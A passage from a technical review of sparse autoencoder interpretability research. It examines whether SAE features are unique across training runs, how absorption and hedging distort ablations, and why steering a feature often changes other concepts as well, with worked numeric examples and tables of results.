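| RAVEL disentangle score | 0.697 | 0.290 |

The first two measures depend only on the encoder, so they did not detect the damage. RAVEL did, but a shuffled decoder is a much cruder fault than a feature that mixes country with continent. The shuffled SAE's score of 0.29 is well below what an edit with no effect would get, which suggests that it disrupted the model's answers in general.

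Two other SAEBench measures also test separation by intervention, but they measure the effect on a probe instead of the language model's answers:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a probe to recognise a profession from biased data, for example with only male doctors and female nurses. It then ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. As *Feature Hedging* (2025) points out, a few features should be enough if the SAE has separated the concepts.
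- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a probe for each of several professions. It ablates the features that matter most to one probe, and subtracts the average fall in the other probes' accuracy from the fall in that probe's accuracy.

Chanin found both selectivity tests unfit for use. When the tests ablated 500 features, scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse. With the standard setting of 10 features, scores from repeated TPP runs on the same SAE had a standard deviation equal to 39% of their average.

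Chanin also tested the measures on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions, which made it possible to check how well an SAE had recovered them. At the standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with the quality of the recovered directions (−0.03). SCR had a correlation of 0.65, but it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

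These results weaken earlier claims that relied on SCR and TPP. For example, *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) interprets higher scores on these measures as signs of better disentanglement. The results don't affect the findings of Chaudhary and Geiger or of Mueller and colleagues, which don't depend on either measure.

The RAVEL score passed the checks that Chanin could apply, but it needs a real language model, so nobody can compare it with known directions in the same way. The score also depends on the SAE's training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), brief extra training with a loss that included the model's output substantially improved the RAVEL scores of ReLU SAEs. A poor result for one SAE therefore may not hold for others on the same model.

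### Whether the missing labels excuse the result

One could object that SAEs were never trained for these tests. Their training uses no labels for country or continent, while DAS trains on the kind of edit that the tests measure, so it would be surprising if SAEs matched DAS. An SAE might also divide the model's information differently, for example with separate features for France and Japan instead of one for "country".

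SAEs are not trained to separate these attributes, which is a good reason not to treat the gap between SAEs and DAS as a failure in itself. It is a weaker defence of SAEs in the comparison with neurons, which were not trained to separate the attributes either. Chaudhary and Geiger, and Mueller and colleagues, used labels in the same way to train the masks for SAE features and for neurons. A mask can select any number of features, so an SAE with a separate feature for each country could still do well. It would be at a disadvantage if the test included countries missing from the training data, but Chaudhary and Geiger drew their training and test pairs from the same 40 cities.

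DAS also helps show whether a failure comes from the SAE or the model. Huang and colleagues found that none of their five supervised methods could cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. The model itself may not separate these attributes, so an SAE that mixes them could be describing the model correctly. But in GPT-2 small, DAS separated country from continent almost perfectly. The information was therefore available in linear directions, and the four SAEs did not divide it in a way that let the masks use it.

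These results count against the second premise of the argument for causal claims, that an SAE finds the directions the model uses, at least for these SAEs and attributes. SAE features could still be useful for finding unexpected concepts, where a researcher has no labels to train DAS on. The tests cover a narrow range of concepts, mostly facts about cities, and they score sets of features. A single feature could have cleaner effects than the set that contains it. But before claiming that a feature for France affects only a city's country, a researcher would have to change that feature and ask the model about the city's continent and language as well.

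## Whether training finds one true set of features

The tests on cities covered only a few SAEs and attributes, but there is a more general reason to doubt the second premise. Very different sets of features can reach about the same training loss, so two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations about equally well using features for different concepts. A causal claim about a feature from one of these SAEs might therefore reflect the training run as much as the language model.

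### Why a low loss leaves several answers

Reconstruction error alone reveals almost nothing about individual features. If an autoencoder rebuilds its input perfectly, its features can be mixed in any reversible way without changing the reconstruction, as long as the decoder first undoes the mixing. Joshi and colleagues imagine a solution with one feature for speech and another for music. A solution that blends speech and music in both features would reconstruct the input equally well, so nothing justifies the two labels.

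Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that even perfect knowledge of the data's distribution doesn't solve this problem. If several independent factors produced the data, there are always infinitely many ways to mix them into new variables that each depend on all the old ones but together have exactly the same distribution. The simplest case is the rotation that Eastwood and Williams describe. Two independent factors that both follow a standard bell curve form a round cloud when plotted against each other, and rotating the cloud doesn't change its distribution, so a method needs some further assumption to identify the original factors.

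An SAE also assumes that concepts combine by addition and that only a few are present at once. Under these assumptions, most points in the plot lie on one axis or the other instead of forming a round cloud. If the axes were rotated, each of those points would take two non-zero numbers to describe instead of one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SAEs must fail.

Sparsity can still be too weak to pick out one answer. Suppose that an SAE has the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71), and that the activation is (3, 1). Then

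3d₁ + 1d₂ = 2d₁ + 1.41d₃ = (3, 1)

Both solutions are exact and use two features, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 has the same loss for either. But the second feature is active in one and the third in the other. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable for some sets of directions. For these sets, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same directions but differ in which concepts they detect in a text.

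Training for sparsity can also favour the wrong features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with room for nine could instead learn one feature for each combination, such as "blue square". As with the circle of weekdays, the L1 penalty is lower for a single feature that points between two perpendicular directions than for one feature in each, so training favours "blue square" even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

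Joshi and colleagues use the term "proxy gaming" for reports that conclude an SAE has found the model's concepts because it has a low reconstruction error, few active features and descriptions that score well. That conclusion requires the features to equal the concepts, apart from order and scale, but the evidence shows only that the SAE is one of possibly many with a low loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on synthetic data that shows how large this gap can be. Of 128 known directions, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. For a language model, nobody knows the right k.

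### Training again from a different seed

If the loss had one clear best solution, SAEs that start from different random weights should end up with the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. The researchers then paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity within pairs (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular). They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

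Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia activations, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. The feature paired with it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on short strings of characters inside longer words. On average, though, features that recurred in more runs had better descriptions.

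Earlier, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed, though it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that this work used smaller SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and they too found that such SAEs agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, and for each feature counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.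 This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's, because it ignores the encoder and lets several features match the same one.

The instability depends heavily on the SAE's design, as the table shows. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
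| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK, k = 32 | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of TopK SAE features were still unstable. High stability doesn't prove that the features are correct, because a loss that favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features can do so in every run.

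Most of the unstable features had little effect on the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of features from the reconstruction, deleting unstable features changed the model's loss much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. A researcher who studies a feature with a large effect is therefore less likely to have picked an unstable one. Unstable features were also active less often, and their descriptions were more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features.

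The unstable features may also reflect something real. Together, they occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and directions computed from the unstable features of one SAE approximated those of other SAEs well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, with 80 true directions spread over the whole space and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also recovered the plane but divided it differently each time, so a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

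This could explain some of the instability in GPT-2, but the evidence there is weaker. The unstable features spanned the equivalent of 59 to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, so knowing that a direction lies in that space narrows it down very little.

### Changing the number of features

A researcher also has to choose how many features an SAE has. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest with a similarity of 0.7 or more. Adding one of these to the smallest SAE usually improved its reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, a feature for "make sure" had a closest match with a similarity of only about 0.3. On texts where the feature was active, reconstruction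 error rose by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and by 0.29 in the larger one.

Smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete, but larger ones combine concepts in single features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It rebuilt each direction from about 4 of its own 2,304 features. The direction of a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

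The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance of the directions, so these parts do not fully account for an "Einstein" feature. The result is still good evidence that many features in large SAEs are not basic units. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size is right and that researchers should choose one to suit their task.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Some of these differences follow recognisable patterns. In feature splitting, one feature of a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for words that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They detect splitting with a probe limited to a few features. If the probe recognises the letter clearly better with two features than with one, the concept has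 probably split. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test and gives the threshold as a rise of 0.03 in the F1 score, which combines how often a detector's positive results are right with how many of the true cases it finds.

Feature splitting is fairly harmless if the researcher knows about it. Ablating the lower-case feature does not affect capital letters, but the researcher can ablate both features.

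Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1), so that the activation on "short" is (1, 1). An ideal SAE would use two features of strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. But the SAE can lower the penalty to 1.41λ, with an equally good reconstruction, if its "short" feature points along (0.71, 0.71) and its "starts with S" feature is inactive on this word. The "short" feature has then absorbed the "starts with S" direction, and the "starts with S" feature is active on S-words except "short".

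Now suppose the model's preference for "S" as the first letter is 4 times the first coordinate, and compare "short" with "snake", which has no feature of its own. All the numbers are invented.

| Word | Edit | Activation | Preference for "S" |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake | None | (1, 0) | 4 |
| snake | Ablate the "starts with S" feature | (0, 0) | 0 |
| short | None | (1, 1) | 4 |
| short | Ablate the "starts with S" feature | (1, 1) | 4 |
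| short | Ablate the "short" feature | (0, 0) | 0 |
| short | Remove the concept "starts with S" | (0, 1) | 0 |

Ablating the "starts with S" feature on "short" has no effect, because the feature is already inactive. A researcher could conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter here, even though the model uses it exactly as it does for "snake". If features for individual words have absorbed the letter in one case out of five, the average effect of the ablation is 3.2, although the concept contributes 4 every time. Ablating the "short" feature removes the information about the first letter along with the information about the word itself.

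Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the others. One feature in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction pointed towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. On this word, ablating it had a far larger effect than ablating any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

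Absorption can occur even in a simple model. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four perpendicular directions, so the first premise held perfectly. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently, but absorption occurred when one concept appeared only together with another. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language model SAEs they tested, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

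The third pattern, hedging, affects SAEs with too few features. *Feature Hedging* describes how such an SAE mixes correlated concepts to lower its reconstruction error. Suppose an SAE has one feature for two concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second occurs only with the first, in a quarter of the cases where the first is present. If the feature points along (1, 0), the average squared error in these cases is 0.25. If it points along (0.96, 0.29), the error falls to 0.17 (ignoring the penalty and the offsets). But ablating this feature on a text with only the first concept also subtracts some of the second, changing the activation from (1, 0) to about (0.08, −0.28).

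Adding features can reduce hedging, because each concept can have its own feature. But Paulo and Belrose note that absorption increases as features are added, so no number of features avoids both problems.

### A control with random weights

Even a reproducible, well-described feature might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They randomised all the weights in some copies and kept the trained input-token vectors in others. As a further control, they gave a trained model new random noise in place of a token's vector each time the token appeared.

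A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked words in new texts activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the scores for the noise control were close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest model. This fits what Bricken and colleagues found when they shuffled the weights of a one-layer transformer.

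A random network could produce such features because it still turns the same word into similar activations, and any given word appears in only a small share of the text. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those from trained models responded to more varied tokens in later layers. They stress that SAEs can still capture what a trained model has learned. Their result concerns the scores, which alone cannot show that a feature is part of the computation the model learned.

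Stability across seeds distinguished a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on the random-weight model, most of the stable features disappeared, although the features' descriptions could still score highly. A feature that recurs across seeds is therefore better evidence for the second premise than one that only has a high-scoring description.

### Methods with guarantees

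Some researchers have changed the training so that it provably has only one solution under certain assumptions. In 2025, Joshi and colleagues proposed sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts. The researcher doesn't need to know which concepts or how many. The autoencoder reconstructs the difference between the two inputs' activations instead of the activations themselves, so whatever the inputs have in common cancels out.

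Suppose some pairs differ only in sentiment, others only in topic, and others in both. If the sentiment direction is (1, 0) and the topic direction is (0, 1), a solution with these two directions as its features needs only one active feature for each pair of the first two types. A solution that mixes the two concepts needs two. Joshi and colleagues explain that with sufficiently varied pairs, the method recovers the concepts that change, up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, however, every difference lies along (1, 1) and the method finds one feature for both. Choosing the pairs is therefore a form of supervision, even though nobody labels them. The guarantee also covers only what the features represent, not how cleanly they steer the output.

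Nelson and colleagues keep ordinary activations and make three changes to a TopK SAE. It keeps the k values that are largest in size, whether positive or negative, so one feature can cover a direction and its opposite. A penalty pushes directions that are active together towards right angles. And the encoder calculates the strengths in five steps instead of one. The second change relates to a condition that their proof requires,

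(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with a small δ. Here D contains the decoder directions, and z is any set of strengths for the features that are active on either of two inputs. The earlier example with the activation (3, 1) shows why this helps. The two solutions differ by z = (1, 1, −1.41), for which ‖z‖² is 4 but Dz is zero. The condition rules out such a z, and with it the ambiguity.

The theorem also assumes that the SAE reconstructs activations almost perfectly and that features occur in varied combinations, so that two texts sometimes share one feature and no other. An ideal SAE with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" violates this second assumption, because two texts that share the first feature always share the second. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the ideal features in cases of absorption, and two runs could agree perfectly on the absorbed version.

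On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions, the three changes together raised the overlap between two runs' active features for a given activation from 0.11 for a TopK SAE to 0.997. Overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. On Pythia-160M the results were mixed.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions across runs | Overlap of active features |
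|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the angle penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The simplest change gave the most stable features, while the version with the lowest error gave the least stable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution for the more complex encoder. A guarantee that holds on synthetic data does not yet hold for a language model.

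Gerasimov and colleagues tried a more practical remedy. They collected features from several runs and used the ones that recurred most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, and its features were more stable. This reduces differences between seeds but doesn't correct errors common to every run.

### What remains true of a feature that is not unique

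A feature's effect can be real even if the feature isn't unique. Steering adds a specific vector to an activation, and the resulting change in the output is a fact about the model, however the researcher found the vector. If a second SAE lacks the feature, adding the same vector still produces the same result.

The reply is weaker for ablation, because the size of the edit depends on the encoder. In the example with the activation (3, 1), both solutions use the first direction, but its strength is 3 in one and 2 in the other. Ablating it leaves (0, 1) in the first and (1, 1) in the second. The "effect of ablating the feature" can therefore have two values even though the model, the activation and the direction are the same.

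Researchers can still claim that a particular edit, on particular inputs, changes the output by a measured amount. This doesn't establish that the model itself has a unit for the concept, or that the feature's effect is everything the concept contributes. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly argue that such an effect supports a claim about the edit, and that explaining what the model does without the edit takes further evidence.

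How unique the features need to be depends on what a researcher wants to do with them. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require identifying the subspace that holds a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual features. A claim about a group of unstable features could therefore hold across seeds even if claims about the individual features do not. To test a claim about one feature, a researcher can train several SAEs and check whether the feature and its effect reappear. This would not reveal absorption, because the loss encourages it in every run. To find absorption, the researcher has to collect texts known to contain the concept and look for those on which the feature is inactive.

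## Why a feature with one meaning can have several effects

A feature can respond to a single concept and reappear in every training run without satisfying the fourth premise, that later layers use it as one unit. Suppose a feature is active only on sentences with positive sentiment and its direction is (0.6, 0.8), while later layers read sentiment along (1, 0) and tense along (0, 1). Adding 5 units of the feature adds (3, 4) to the activation, which moves the sentiment reading by 3 and the tense reading by 4. Steering the feature therefore changes tense more than sentiment, even though the feature detects only sentiment.

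The encoder might multiply the first coordinate, sentiment, by 1.67 and ignore the second, tense. The feature's strength is then about 5 on both (3, 4) and (3, 0), and 0 on (0, 4), so it does not respond to tense. But steering adds the decoder direction, which points more towards tense than towards sentiment.

An SAE could learn such a direction through hedging, for example if most positive sentences in its training data are in the past tense. The model itself could also use this direction. Suppose it writes positive sentiment as (3, 4), and another feature adds (0, −4) when a positive sentence is in the present tense. The tense reading is then correct on ordinary text and becomes incorrect only when a researcher changes one of the two features without the other.

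Adding a small amount of a feature's direction changes any later quantity by roughly that amount times the dot product of the direction and the quantity's gradient. Attribution patching uses the same approximation. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses it to explain why steering one feature changes many later ones. A feature is selective if its direction is perpendicular to the gradients of all the other concepts. A description of the texts that activate the feature gives no information about those angles.

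### A test with four known concepts

To measure how often this problem occurs, Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates sentences labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. They generated 382,459 sentences for training SAEs and 1,007 for testing them.

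Concepts in real text are often correlated, so the researchers also made versions of the training data in which two concepts were correlated. They repeated sentences that combined two chosen values, such as positive sentiment and science, until the correlation reached a set level between 0 and 1. The test sentences had no such correlation.

They trained four kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Two were ReLU and TopK SAEs. The third, SpADE, makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in the activation space, and the fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from pairs of inputs. For comparison, they used an SAE with random weights, public SAEs trained on ordinary text, the neurons (here, coordinates of a layer's output) and linear probes trained on the labels.

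The SAEs did well on most of the correlational scores. Disentanglement was high, meaning that most features were informative about only one concept. Simple classifiers could also recover every concept almost perfectly from the features. The neurons did not score as well. But completeness was low for all the SAEs, because each concept was spread over many features. Giving a probe more than about 10 features generally helped little, but with ReLU SAEs the probe was still improving at 50.

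The probes matched single concepts better than any SAE feature did, until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. Among the SAEs, SSAEs were best or close to best, and their scores stayed steady even when the two values always occurred together.

From these results, the researchers predicted that steering would be selective. They expected any failure to come from one feature out of ten having too little effect on its own concept, not from the feature affecting other concepts.

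### Scores for steering

To test this, they set the feature best correlated with each value to five times its highest activity in the training data, kept the error term, and measured the effects with the last-layer probe. The table shows the average independence and selectivity for SAEs trained with a weak (0.1) or strong (0.9) correlation between two values.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
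|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering generally raised the intended value but also changed many others, the opposite of the failure the researchers had predicted. At a selectivity of 0.29, the unwanted changes together are about 3.4 times as large as the intended one.

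These selectivity scores make the side effects sound larger than they are, because the score adds up many small changes. The other concepts have seven to nine values in total, depending on which concept the researchers steer. At a selectivity of 0.29, the typical unwanted change is therefore 40 to 50% of the intended one, and at 0.84 it is about 15%. A shift from present to past also counts twice, because it raises one value and lowers the other. A feature that changed every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, so even the ReLU features are more selective than that.

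Some features were much more selective than average. The best one in an SSAE for Pythia scored 1.29, compared with an average of 0.50 for that SAE. The average is a poor guide to any particular feature, so researchers have to measure the one they want to make a claim about.

The results also give little support to hedging as the main cause. If correlations in the SAE's training data were responsible, selectivity should fall as the correlation rises. Selectivity fell for TopK SAEs on Pythia but rose for TopK SAEs on Gemma. Side effects were also already common at a correlation of 0.1. The models may still have learned correlations between concepts from their own training data, which the researchers did not control.

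### How effects can add up and still spread

Mueller and colleagues also tested disjointness by steering pairs of features at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. The R² between the sum of the separate effects and the joint effect was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE in the table above, so the features were almost perfectly disjoint.

Features can be disjoint and still have side effects, as the triangle example showed. The sentiment feature from the start of this section is another case. Suppose its SAE also has a past-tense feature with direction (0.8, −0.6).

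| Edit | Change in sentiment | Change in tense |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 units of the sentiment feature | 3 | 4 |
| Add 5 units of the tense feature | 4 | −3 |
| Add both | 7 | 1 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the two above it, although each feature changes both concepts. (The tense feature even moves tense the wrong way.)

For the SSAEs, perfect additivity is almost guaranteed by the setup. The researchers trained them on the last layer, which the probe also reads, so almost nothing nonlinear comes between the edit and the measurement. The ReLU and TopK SAEs were on a middle layer, so their results are more informative. Even there, R² can be high despite small interactions, because effects vary so much between strengths of 0.1 and 5 that small errors barely lower it.

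No later layers were involved in the SSAE results, so the SSAEs' low selectivity must come from the angles between the decoder directions and the directions the probe reads, as in the two-dimensional example. SSAEs were among the best at matching features to concepts, but their decoder directions still changed more than one concept at a time.

### Objections to the steering test

The size of the edits, five times a feature's maximum, cannot explain the side effects in the SSAE results. Every effect there grows in proportion to the edit, so a smaller edit would shrink the intended and unwanted changes equally and leave selectivity the same. Edit size is a more serious concern for the middle-layer SAEs, because values so far outside a feature's normal range might push the model into a state it never reaches by itself. The additive effects of these SAEs suggest that the later layers respond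 roughly linearly, but Mueller and colleagues did not report selectivity at lower strengths.

The probes could also be inaccurate. If the tense probe responded to sentiment, a feature that affected only sentiment would appear to change tense. The researchers checked that each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. However, they used ordinary sentences for this check, and a probe might behave differently on strongly steered activations. A probe also measures what the last layer represents, which may differ from what the model then writes.

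The choice of features may also be a problem, since the feature that best detects a concept may not be the one that best controls it. In an appendix, Mueller and colleagues therefore chose features by their estimated effect on the probe. The effects were generally much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower. This makes sense because the method selects features for a large effect on the target and ignores their effects on everything else.

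Using only four concepts probably makes the features look better than they are, since adding concepts can never raise the score. The narrow set of sentences is a greater concern, because SAEs trained on varied text might learn different directions. The steering scores do not include the public SAEs.

The ReLU SAEs were also hardly sparse. About 45% of their features were active at a time for Pythia and 50% for Gemma, compared with about 2.4% and 0.6% for the TopK SAEs. The ReLU scores of around 0.3 are therefore weak evidence about the much sparser SAEs that researchers usually study. The TopK scores are better evidence, and they still show substantial side effects.

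The experiment has no steering scores for neurons, so it cannot show whether features are more selective than neurons. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) provides some evidence that sparsity helps. It compares an SAE that has an L1 penalty with an otherwise identical autoencoder that has an L2 penalty, which shrinks values without making many of them zero. The researchers used an optimiser to steer the features towards a target class and measured how far the distances to the other classes drifted. The L2 version caused more drift in three language models, up to 4.9 times as much. But this method can change many features at once, and distance to a class is an indirect measure of the output.

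Less detailed tests can also easily miss side effects on other concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a steering test can measure how much general ability a model loses without testing any off-target concept. A feature that turned every positive sentence into the past tense could pass such a test.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

If side effects come from overlapping directions, training an SAE to keep its directions apart might reduce the overlap and remove the side effects. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Superposition Without Interference?*. They assume that an activation is an exact sum of n unit directions with strengths z, and that the model computes each strength as the dot product of the activation with that direction. Because the directions overlap, the model gets Gz instead of z, where G is the matrix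 of dot products between all pairs of directions. A matrix A turns the strengths into scores for the possible outputs, so the model's scores are AGz instead of the ideal Az.

Now suppose a researcher adds δ to the strength of feature j. The gap between the model's scores and the ideal ones becomes

A(G − I)(z + δeⱼ)

where I is the identity matrix and eⱼ is 1 for feature j and 0 for the rest. Multiplying by A stretches a vector by at most some factor, written ‖A‖, and converting scores to probabilities at least halves the distance between them. Squaring the gap and averaging over features gives

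average squared gap ≤ ½‖A‖² E‖(G − I)z‖² + ½‖A‖² δ²(n − 1)μ

where E is the average over inputs and μ is the average squared cosine similarity between two different directions. The first term is interference that exists before the edit, and the second is what the edit adds. Both are zero if all the directions are perpendicular.

For example, in the earlier triangle of three directions, each direction has a similarity of −0.5 with the other two, so (n − 1)μ is 0.5. Adding 2 units of one feature to an activation of zero gives the readings (2, −1, −1) instead of (2, 0, 0). The squared gap in the readings is 2, which equals δ² times 0.5.

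An SAE with more features than dimensions cannot make this term zero. The Welch bound, a standard inequality that the researchers cite, implies that (n − 1)μ is at least n/m − 1 for n features in m dimensions. For their SAE, with 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, that is about 27. With ‖A‖ and δ both equal to 1, the theorem then allows an average squared gap of more than 13. The squared gap between two probability distributions can never exceed 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. A real SAE might do better because its encoder discards most weak readings, which the theorem does not account for.

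Miller and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 2 2B. They took a public TopK SAE for a middle layer and trained it further on maths problems, with a penalty on the squared similarities between its directions. They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE into the model so that all information passed through it, and fine-tuned the model around it. A stronger penalty made the directions closer to perpendicular and did not reduce accuracy on maths problems.

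The intervention used 12 features for male first names and 30 word problems about men. Wherever one name's feature was active, the intervention turned it off and added another name's feature. The table compares the penalties over all 3,960 combinations. Shared wording is the fraction of the original answer's tokens that appear in the same order in the new answer. Feature divergence measures how much the mix of active features changed, and lower is better.

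| Penalty | New name appears | Shared wording | Feature divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 74.9% | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The new name appeared more often as the penalty increased, so the intended effect clearly improved. The evidence about side effects is much weaker. The strictest penalty was only slightly better than none on the last two measures, and the confidence intervals for shared wording overlap. The two middle penalties were worse than none, even though they also made the directions closer to perpendicular. The test also did not score other specific concepts, and changing a name should not change the answer to a maths problem.

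### Why perpendicular directions are not enough

The theorem compares the model's output with an ideal in which the model reads each feature's strength perfectly. Even in that ideal, a feature's effect, which A determines, may involve several concepts. The sentiment and tense directions in the earlier table, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), are perpendicular, so the model can read their strengths without interference and the gap in the theorem is zero. Steering either one still changes both sentiment and tense.

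Features don't need perpendicular directions to be selective. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. If later layers read the first concept along (1, −0.75) and the second along (0, 1.25), adding one unit of either feature changes the reading of its own concept by 1 and leaves the other unchanged. Whether a feature is selective depends on the angles between its direction and the directions that later layers read. The angles between features matter only to the extent that they are related to those angles.

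The SSAE results support this, because the side effects came from the angle between features and probes. Mueller and colleagues similarly suggest that optimising for perpendicular features may not recover independent mechanisms. They did not vary the angles between features, so their experiment does not show how much a penalty would help.

Duan's results suggest that the reason differs between models. For 300 features in each of four models, he added one unit of the feature's direction and counted how many later features changed noticeably, relative to the size of the change in the model's token scores (logits). He also measured how consistent each feature's effect was across texts. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor of clean steering was how crowded a feature's direction was by similar ones. In Pythia-70M, the direction's direct effect on the logits was a better predictor of side effects.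 In Gemma-2-2B, properties of the encoder were the most useful predictors, but all predictions were weaker.

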